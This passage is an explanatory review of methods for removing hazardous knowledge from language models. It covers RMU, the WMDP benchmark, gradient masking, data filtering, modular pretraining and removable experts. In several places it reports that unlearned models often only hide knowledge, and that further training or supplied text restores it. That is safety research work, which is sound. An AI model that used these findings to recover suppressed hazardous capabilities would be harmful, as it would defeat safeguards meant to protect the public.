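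A developer may not need to remove every part of a dangerous capability, because the capability fails if any essential part is missing. But a user might supply a missing fact, or the model might work it out from general knowledge. Removing facts therefore probably gives less protection as models get better at reasoning.

### Removing examples or removing a concept

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, proposed separate names for them in April 2026. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and S_full all the examples in D that represent the same concept or behavior as S. The goals are then

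untraining: match a model trained on D without S

unlearning: match a model trained on D without S_full

Training involves chance, so "match" refers to the distribution of models that training could produce. A common definition of untraining limits how much the distribution after untraining can differ from the distribution after retraining without the removed data, using the same kind of guarantee as differential privacy.

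A model that classifies shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because the remaining data contain many others, but it no longer recognizes the star, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of the concept "circle or star", it recognizes no circles or stars.

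Untraining removes what a model gained from particular examples. It has a large effect on memorized content, such as a one-of-a-kind photograph of a bittern in reeds, and little effect on a procedure that many other examples teach. Untraining suits a person who wants their data deleted. A developer removing dangerous knowledge usually wants unlearning instead, because it doesn't matter which documents the knowledge came from.

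Unlearning is harder to specify, because a forget set (the examples a model is meant to forget) rarely identifies a single concept. Twenty articles about one virus could represent that virus, all viruses, or the laboratory methods the articles describe. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also acknowledge that it may be impossible to list every relevant example in the training data.

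Their illustration also assumes that a model trained without circles and stars cannot recognize them. But a model trained without documents about a dangerous procedure might still work it out from general science. Unlearning could then fully meet the definition above and still leave the dangerous ability in place.

### Abilities that outlast the deleted data

A model can also stop reproducing the forget set but keep an ability it gained from that data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call such an ability a derived capability. Their main example is a model that its developer trained, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model.

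Suppose that training on unauthorized data raised the share of new math problems a model could solve from 40% to 60%. The developer then makes the model refuse every question in that data. If the developer tested only those questions, the removal would look completely successful, even if the model still solved 60% of new problems. A model retrained without the data would solve about 40%, so removing the data's influence also means losing the 20-point gain.

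A developer therefore cannot both delete the influence of the forget set and keep a general ability that came from it. Yoon and colleagues accept that preserving the ability may be useful, but they would call the result suppression or editing. They reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model match one retrained without a precisely defined forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. The two papers thus recommend opposite uses of the word "unlearning", but both recommend testing the two goals differently.

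Comparing the edited model with a retrained one can also show that a method has removed too much. If other documents teach the same ability, the retrained model will have it, and the edited model should too. This overlap seems likely for many procedures, since documents that demonstrate a calculation often help with many related questions.

Even with the comparison, the developer still has to decide what dangerous knowledge to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget "Paris is the capital of France" should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to give no help with explosives has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to sacrifice. These decisions depend on the developer's policy and can't be derived from any set of training documents.

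### How representation misdirection works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a common method for dangerous knowledge. It tries to make a model's internal state uninformative when the model reads text about the dangerous subject. The developer needs a forget set on that subject and a retain set of general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one layer of the model and a random direction u in the space of its internal states. Multiply u by a fixed number c to get a target state.
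2. Run the model on the forget set and measure how far its state at each token is from the target.
3. Run the model on the retain set and measure how far its state at each token is from the state of an unmodified copy.
4. Adjust the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances. Repeat with more text.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the loss as

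loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = sum over forget tokens of ‖new state − c × u‖²

retain loss = sum over retain tokens of ‖new state − old state‖²

where both losses are averages over texts and α determines how strongly the method protects other knowledge. For example, take states with only two numbers, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a token in the forget set produces the state (1, 3), its loss is 5² + 5² = 50. If a token in the retain set used to produce (2, 1) and now produces (2.1, 1), the squared distance is 0.01, and with α = 100 it adds 1 to the total.

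The later layers normally use these states to compute an answer. If every passage about the dangerous subject produces nearly the same state, that state holds little information about the specific question, and the model answers badly.

This loss doesn't measure whether the model still stores the facts. In a 16-layer model, the method leaves the weights of 13 layers unchanged. It also doesn't separate dangerous from harmless content within a forget text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for disturbing the model's internal state indiscriminately, even though different kinds of knowledge overlap there.

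### Measuring success with WMDP and MMLU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of hazardous knowledge, and later papers credit it as the source of RMU. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each checked by at least two experts. The questions avoid revealing dangerous information by covering knowledge that leads up to the most hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

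Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The goal is to lower the WMDP score to 25% while keeping the score on MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, close to its original level. A WMDP score far below 25% would suggest that the knowledge is still there, because consistently avoiding the right answers requires identifying them.

Atil and colleagues combine the two tests into one number. They first correct each score for guessing:

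corrected score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

They then multiply the corrected MMLU score by one minus the corrected WMDP score. A model that gets 58% on WMDP and 64% on MMLU has corrected scores of 0.44 and 0.52, so its combined score is (1 − 0.44) × 0.52 = 0.29. If unlearning reduced WMDP to 25% without affecting MMLU, the combined score would rise to 0.52.

In May 2026 they reported these results for four open models:

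| Model | Unmodified | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Adaptive RMU adjusts c to the size of the original state. The new variant compares only the directions of states and adjusts α during training. RMU clearly helped with Mistral but hardly changed the combined scores of the other three models. The two scores of 0.00 presumably mean that accuracy on MMLU had fallen to about chance, so those models had lost nearly all the general knowledge the test measures.

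RMU may still work on the other models. Atil and colleagues found that the best value of α varied a lot between models and datasets, so a fixed value may have been a poor choice for some of them. Li and colleagues had reported that RMU greatly reduced WMDP scores while preserving most of the MMLU score. But a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another without careful tuning.

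### What multiple-choice scores mix together

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by recalling a fact, working out the answer or ruling out wrong options. If it always rules out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the others, it will score about 50%. Correcting that score for guessing would give an estimate that it knows about a third of the answers, although it might know none.

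WMDP also tests skills directly, since some of its cybersecurity questions require a model to analyze program code or interpret the structure of a file. If a model's score on these questions falls, it may have lost facts about security or become worse at reading code. The second loss would affect a lot of harmless programming.

Even a high score does not show that a model could assist with an attack. Li and colleagues note that the model may lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. They consider a low score more informative, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks knowledge it would need. This is reasonable for an unmodified model, but unlearning can lower the score without removing the knowledge, for instance by disrupting how the model processes any text on the subject.

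MMLU has similar problems because it averages recall, calculation and reasoning into one score. A more informative test would give an edited model the facts it needs to solve a harmless problem using the same field's procedures. If the model solved the problem but could no longer recall the dangerous facts, the editing method would have removed those facts and kept the procedures. If the model failed even with the facts supplied, the method would have damaged the procedures too.

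### Changing entanglement and nothing else

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning causes more damage when a model uses the same internal structure for wanted and unwanted knowledge. Earlier studies tested this by changing the data or the unlearning method, which could have affected the result in other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tried to change only this sharing of structure, called entanglement, in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026).

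They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group, and all other articles were the retain set.

The researchers varied entanglement with gradient masking, a method that controls which weights each article can update. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. While masking was on, biology articles could update only these parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the biology parts off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole network. The six models used masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, and all kept their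 biology parts afterward.

Wybitul and colleagues then measured how distinctly each model represented the subjects. They took 1,024 text samples from each group and averaged the model's final-layer states over each sample to get one point per sample. They used three statistics to compare the resulting clouds of points, for example by comparing the spread within each cloud with the distance between clouds. On all three, more masking moved biology farther from the other subjects, with the largest change between the models with 40% and 60% masking.

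Finally, they applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, particularly for tokens the model predicts confidently, while lowering the loss on other text. Weight divergence regularization trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values. The third method was RMU. None of the methods used information about the masking.

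To compare the models fairly, the researchers looked at the damage each had suffered when its loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows the damage to the models with at least 60% masking as a share of the damage to the model without masking:

| Method | Unrelated subjects | Adjacent subjects |
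|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 1/4 | about 1/4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 3/4 | lower, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 1/4 | no clear difference |

The difference for weight divergence regularization was also within the margin of error for unrelated subjects. RMU did so little damage that cutting that damage to a quarter made little practical difference. The model with only 20% masking also broke the pattern, because with RMU it did about as well as those with at least 60%.

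This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement contributes to the damage, because the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models. In particular, it concentrated biology knowledge in a small group of weights, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of location and entanglement. These properties are different because two subjects could use neighboring weights without sharing any structure, or share structure that extends across the whole network.

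Masking may also have affected how well the models knew biology. The six models started with different losses, so an increase of 0.4 may not mean the same amount of forgetting in each. Each level of masking had only one model, so chance differences in training could explain part of the pattern.

The models were also too small to have much of the general reasoning ability that developers want to preserve. The experiment measured how well they predicted Wikipedia text, and that measure mixes factual knowledge with everything else a language model learns. The results therefore suggest that separate representations make a subject easier to remove, but they don't show whether a large model could lose dangerous facts or procedures and still reason well about harmless biology.

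### Damage to neighboring subjects

Unlearning damaged knowledge of the adjacent subjects more than knowledge of the unrelated ones, partly because the adjacent subjects are more similar to biology and partly because the retain set contained no articles about them. A developer could add such articles, but would first have to identify the subjects at risk. The added articles might also protect some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

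An average score can hide this damage. If a model's accuracy in one of MMLU's 57 subjects fell from 75% to 25%, its average across equally weighted subjects would fall by less than one point. Losses in topics MMLU does not cover would not appear in the score.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for losses of this kind by generating new test questions. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of questions that the original model could answer. The researchers designed the questions to find gaps, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a typical user would get such responses. But it shows that a model can do well on standard tests and still have large gaps in its harmless knowledge.

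Some of the lost knowledge may be useful because it concerns a danger. Li and colleagues point out that removing cybersecurity knowledge can harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, use the original. This helps those specialists, but not ordinary users who need harmless knowledge from the same field.

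### Hiding knowledge or removing it

A model that no longer gives an answer may still store it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests for this difference. Some recent methods are designed to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It compares each question with the material to be forgotten and, if they are similar enough, rotates the model's internal state away from that material. All other questions pass through the unmodified model, so general ability hardly changes.

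They tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. One TOFU measure compares the edited model with a model that never trained on the chosen authors, using the probabilities each gives to right and wrong answers. If the resulting p-value is above 0.05, the two models count as indistinguishable. When the method was used to suppress two authors, the p-value was 0.77 for a model with 1 billion weights and 0.92 for one with 3 billion, although all the information was still in the weights.

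This test was easy to pass because two authors supply only 40 questions, too few to detect small differences. When the 1-billion-weight model had to suppress ten authors, the test distinguished the models (p = 0.0014). Still, the result for two authors shows that a model can keep all of the knowledge and, at least on a short test, behave like one that never had it.

Methods that do change the weights often have a similar effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual multiple-choice test. Yet 14 of the 23 models still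 gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the figure may slightly overstate how much knowledge the models had kept. A model with no knowledge of cybersecurity could sometimes pick the right answer because it is better written or more plausible. Testing a model that had never trained on the forget set would show how often this happens.

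Knowledge that a model appears to have forgotten is often still recoverable, according to *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues. Their underlying study, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), used facts about fictional authors and only one model, with 3 billion weights, so its results may not apply equally to hazardous knowledge in larger models.

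Some of the evidence that unlearning is shallow is also in doubt. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce so much new information that they may teach the model the answers again. Even if the knowledge had been completely removed, such a test would make it seem to have been only hidden. Researchers can check for this by giving the same test to a model that never had the knowledge. The paper also found that results vary considerably between tasks.

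No set of questions can prove that knowledge is gone from a model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about private data, and it applies equally to dangerous knowledge. Broader tests can provide stronger evidence, but the model may still reveal the knowledge in a situation nobody tested.

Hiding dangerous knowledge without removing it may be enough if a company keeps a model's weights secret and controls how people use it. Hiding offers much weaker protection once the weights are public, because the company no longer controls what users do with the model. Removing the knowledge would be more useful in that case, but there is rarely good evidence that current methods achieve this. This is one reason some researchers instead filter dangerous text out of the training data, or use gradient masking or removable experts to keep the knowledge learned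 from it separate from the start.

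## Can dangerous knowledge be kept separable by design?

Developers can make some dangerous knowledge separable from the rest of a model if they plan for it. They can leave the relevant text out of the training data, train the knowledge into weights that they later delete, or move it into removable parts of an existing model. In tests, each approach lowered performance on a chosen subject with little effect on average general ability. The evidence is strongest for specific facts. A procedure that harmless text also teaches will probably remain in the model, and a capable model may be able to work out some of the missing facts.

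### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. Their filter used a list of terms that another language model extracted from documents related to hazardous biology. The strong version dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which approved nearly half of them. The researchers trained all the models on 550 billion tokens, so they used a little of the remaining data twice for the filtered models.

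The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, the standard test of hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the researchers removed any that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options together, so it could not compare them. Random guessing scores about 25% in both formats. The table shows scores in percent, and the last column averages scores on MMLU (exam questions) and three tests of language and common sense.

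| | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. With the options shown, the model knew an estimated 14% of the answers after correcting for guessing, compared with 24% without the filter. That 14% may come from knowledge of ordinary biology or from skill at eliminating wrong options. In another experiment, filtered models often scored higher after training on deliberately false biology documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the questions.

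O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions, so the results are weak evidence about models that know much more. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third.

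Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even in the version that used the classifier throughout. But a developer who also wants a full version of the model for approved specialists has to train a second one.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still read a passage and use the information in it.

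This matters for models that can search the web, although a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. Circuit breaking is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. It made models worse at using the supplied abstracts. Developers can combine it with filtering, which leaves less knowledge for the scrambling to hide.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can pick up from many sources. By the same reasoning, filtering should work less well for procedures that many harmless documents demonstrate, as they seem to do for simple calculations. The results on open-book questions are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test facts and procedures separately.

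### Filtering single tokens

A document filter discards a whole article even if only a few sentences are dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* instead uses a classifier to mark individual tokens, and the model either isn't trained to predict those tokens or never receives them as input. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

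For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering. It also became more effective as models grew. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

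These tests do not separate medical facts from medical procedures, such as working out a diagnosis. The paper acknowledges that its classifier selects text related to medical *knowledge*, while the real target is text that improves medical *capabilities*. The influence studies found that text can improve a capability without mentioning the subject, and a classifier that selects text by topic would miss such text.

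### Filtering in protein models

Biology also has models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the available proteins and others only on proteins that don't come from viruses.

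Filtering mainly hurt performance on viral proteins. It raised the loss on them at every model size, and by more in larger models, but changed the loss on other proteins by at most about 0.01 bits per predicted position. Another test measured how well the models ranked mutations by their effects on a protein. On viral proteins, the rank correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 from the smallest filtered model to the largest. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

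Most of the loss also came from one family of viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and they warn that the tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

Further training on the kind of data that had been filtered out restored the lost performance with modest resources. Filtering therefore protects an openly released model only as long as users cannot easily obtain such data and train on it.

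### Training knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Filters depend on accurate labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less aggressive setting would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

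Their alternative is selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues later adapted to vary entanglement. It works as follows:

1. In every layer, set aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the dangerous subject. Their weights are the removable weights.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text on the subject, text on other subjects, and text that the classifier is unsure about.
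3. For text on the subject, run the whole network and calculate the slope of the loss for every weight, but update only the removable weights.
4. For text on other subjects, set the removable weights to zero while the model processes it, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
5. For text in the unsure group, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set the removable weights to zero permanently.

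Selective gradient masking is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024. The original version blocks gradients as they flow backward through the network's activations. This also changes the gradients that reach other weights, and it still lets some weights outside the removable part learn from the dangerous text. Selective gradient masking instead computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the weights outside the removable part.

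Dangerous text in the unsure group can update any weight in step 5, but the damage is limited because labeled text has already reduced the error. As a simplified example, suppose that a network's output is the sum of a retained weight r and a removable weight f, that both start at zero, and that the right output for biology text is 1. Training moves each weight in proportion to the error, which is 1 at the start. Once labeled biology text has raised f to 0.9, the error is only 0.1, so an unlabeled biology text moves r a tenth as far as it would have at the start. If a filter had removed the labeled text but missed the unlabeled one, the error would still have been 1, and r would have moved the full distance.

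Real networks also show an effect researchers call absorption. Once the removable weights specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly updates those weights rather than the retained ones.

### Removing a language and removing biology

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, and hid the labels of some Spanish stories. The model learned much less Spanish from these stories with masking than with filtering, where it learned quickly once even a few got past the filter, but its English was somewhat worse with masking. Masking did better than the original form of gradient routing in both languages. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, less Spanish leaked into the retained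 weights of the larger models.

In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with labels from a real classifier, and removed biology. They compared masking with two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model at equal loss on general text, and also at equal loss on the neighboring subjects. The main drawback was that masking needed about 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general text.

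The Spanish test suggests that masking can remove procedures as well as facts, because using a language requires grammar. But Spanish is easy to separate from English stories, since it has many words and rules that they never use. Biology overlaps much more with related fields. A method for interpreting an experiment might appear in both biology and chemistry articles, and training on the chemistry articles would put it in the retained weights. The Wikipedia test measured only how well the model predicted biology text, so it can't show whether such methods remained.

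### Several versions from one model

Some developers may want to give virologists one version of a model and security researchers another. With filtering, every version needs its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add a small removable module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in the main experiments it also updated the shared weights about half the time. Updating the shared weights lets them learn what the subject has in common with others, but also lets some knowledge specific to that subject leak into them.

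Researchers trained a model with 800 million weights that had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each module can be turned on or off, so one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions. The versions they tested closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, and training took no more computation than training an ordinary model.

When half the data had no labels, the modules did better than filtering. Roland and colleagues measured what fraction of an ordinary model's training would give the same loss on the removed subjects, and found 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Even 0.60 is high, partly because much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights, both methods removed a larger share of what an ordinary model learned about the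 subjects. The researchers suggest that a larger model gains more from subject-specific knowledge, which it can't get from other text.

They acknowledge that strong entanglement could defeat any of these methods.

### Isolating memorized passages

The same idea can isolate verbatim text, which ordinary training scatters through a network. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated stories could update only one group of neurons (the memorization neurons) and all other stories could update only the rest (the general neurons). The model learned more slowly because the general neurons never trained on the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons also made the model worse at new stories, because the general neurons had come to depend on them. The newer masking methods reduce both problems by letting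 some text update all the weights and by training the retained weights to work alone.

Memorization sinks solve them differently. In the small-scale experiments, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were active for every passage. When these shared neurons memorized something specific to one passage, training on other passages tended to overwrite it. The remaining 30% formed a pool, and each passage activated its own fixed selection of about 30% of that pool. Training on other passages interfered less with the pool neurons, so memorized content built up there. After training, the researchers switched the whole pool off.

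Switching off the pool removed much, but not all, of the memorized text. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, it closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. Performance on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinary model, so the model kept what the repeated stories had taught it about stories in general. The method needs a record of which passages are copies of each other, but it still worked when about 10% of the labels for repeated passages were wrong.

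A later version by the same researchers can remove a single source. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article activated 500 shared neurons and its own selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Two articles' selections therefore overlapped by only 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 neurons on average. To remove an article, the researchers replaced its selection with that of the most similar article.

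The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. The method is therefore well suited to deleting a particular source. To remove dangerous knowledge, a developer has to identify every source of it and decide before training what counts as a source.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All the methods so far require a developer to train a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe a method for models that already have the dangerous knowledge. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, in which a typical layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router gives every expert a score, and only the experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer's output is

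output = g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …

where E₁ is the output of the first selected expert and g₁ is its share of the total weight. For example, if the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5, a standard formula gives those experts weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and the other experts do nothing for that token.

Deleting an expert is easy, but experts in ordinary models do not neatly correspond to subjects. The method, called REX, therefore creates new ones:

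1. Count how often the router selects each expert for hazardous text and for general text. Copy the experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts and cannot use the copies. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
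3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light version of RMU, the unlearning method that makes a model's internal state uninformative on a chosen subject, to what remains.

The comparison in step 1 matters because the experts selected most often for hazardous tokens may also be selected often for all other tokens. An expert selected for 60% of hazardous tokens and 58% of general ones is probably a generalist. An expert selected for 30% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones is a better candidate for copying.

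During step 2, the original experts still contain some hazardous knowledge, but they no longer train on hazardous text, so this knowledge fades as they train on other things. Some of it remains, and the attention layers and other shared parts, which do not change during this step, can also hold some, so the researchers need RMU at the end.

They tested the method on three open models. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. The removal also lasted better than with nine unlearning methods. After ordinary further training, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best of the nine. A score of 42.8% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably keeps some of the knowledge or can work out some of the answers.

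As with other unlearning methods, the small change in the MMLU average could hide larger losses in neighboring subjects.

REX avoids training a model from scratch, and a developer can keep the copies for approved users. But REX probably separates procedures less cleanly than facts. The copies start with everything the original experts could do, including general procedures. When general text also uses a procedure, training keeps that procedure in the original experts, so deleting the copies does not remove it.

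### Could a model rebuild what is missing?

The Wikipedia experiment gives the most direct evidence that models can recover missing facts. Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without the chosen articles and tested it on facts that, as far as they could tell, appeared nowhere else in the training data. The model still favored the right answer for some of them. The researchers call these "inferred facts" because they could apparently be worked out from related articles. Some may have been lucky guesses, or facts that another article stated in words their search missed. But the result agrees with what Sindlinger and colleagues found when they removed the sentences that supported a fact.

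Protein models were less able to make up for missing training data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those families, even though they had trained on many others. They needed examples from a family to predict its proteins well. This is encouraging for filtering, but these models only learn patterns in sequences and cannot read a textbook or reason through a problem in words.

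*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but only up to a certain size. A larger model might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter misses or from some that a user supplies. The paper notes that such a model would probably have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitoring system more chances to detect it.

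Even such a model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, but it may be able to derive a measurement from known principles or piece together a procedure whose steps all appear in harmless text. Removing a few arbitrary facts might therefore protect better than removing many derivable ones, but only if the dangerous task depends on those arbitrary facts and users cannot look them up.

Most of these experiments could not test well whether a model can recover removed facts by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predicted text. A better test would use a harmless subject and a model that reasons well, such as one of those Jin and colleagues edited. Researchers could remove both arbitrary facts and facts that follow from what the model still knows, then give it time to reason. If it recovered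 only the facts it could derive, the test would measure how much less protection removal provides as models get better at reasoning.
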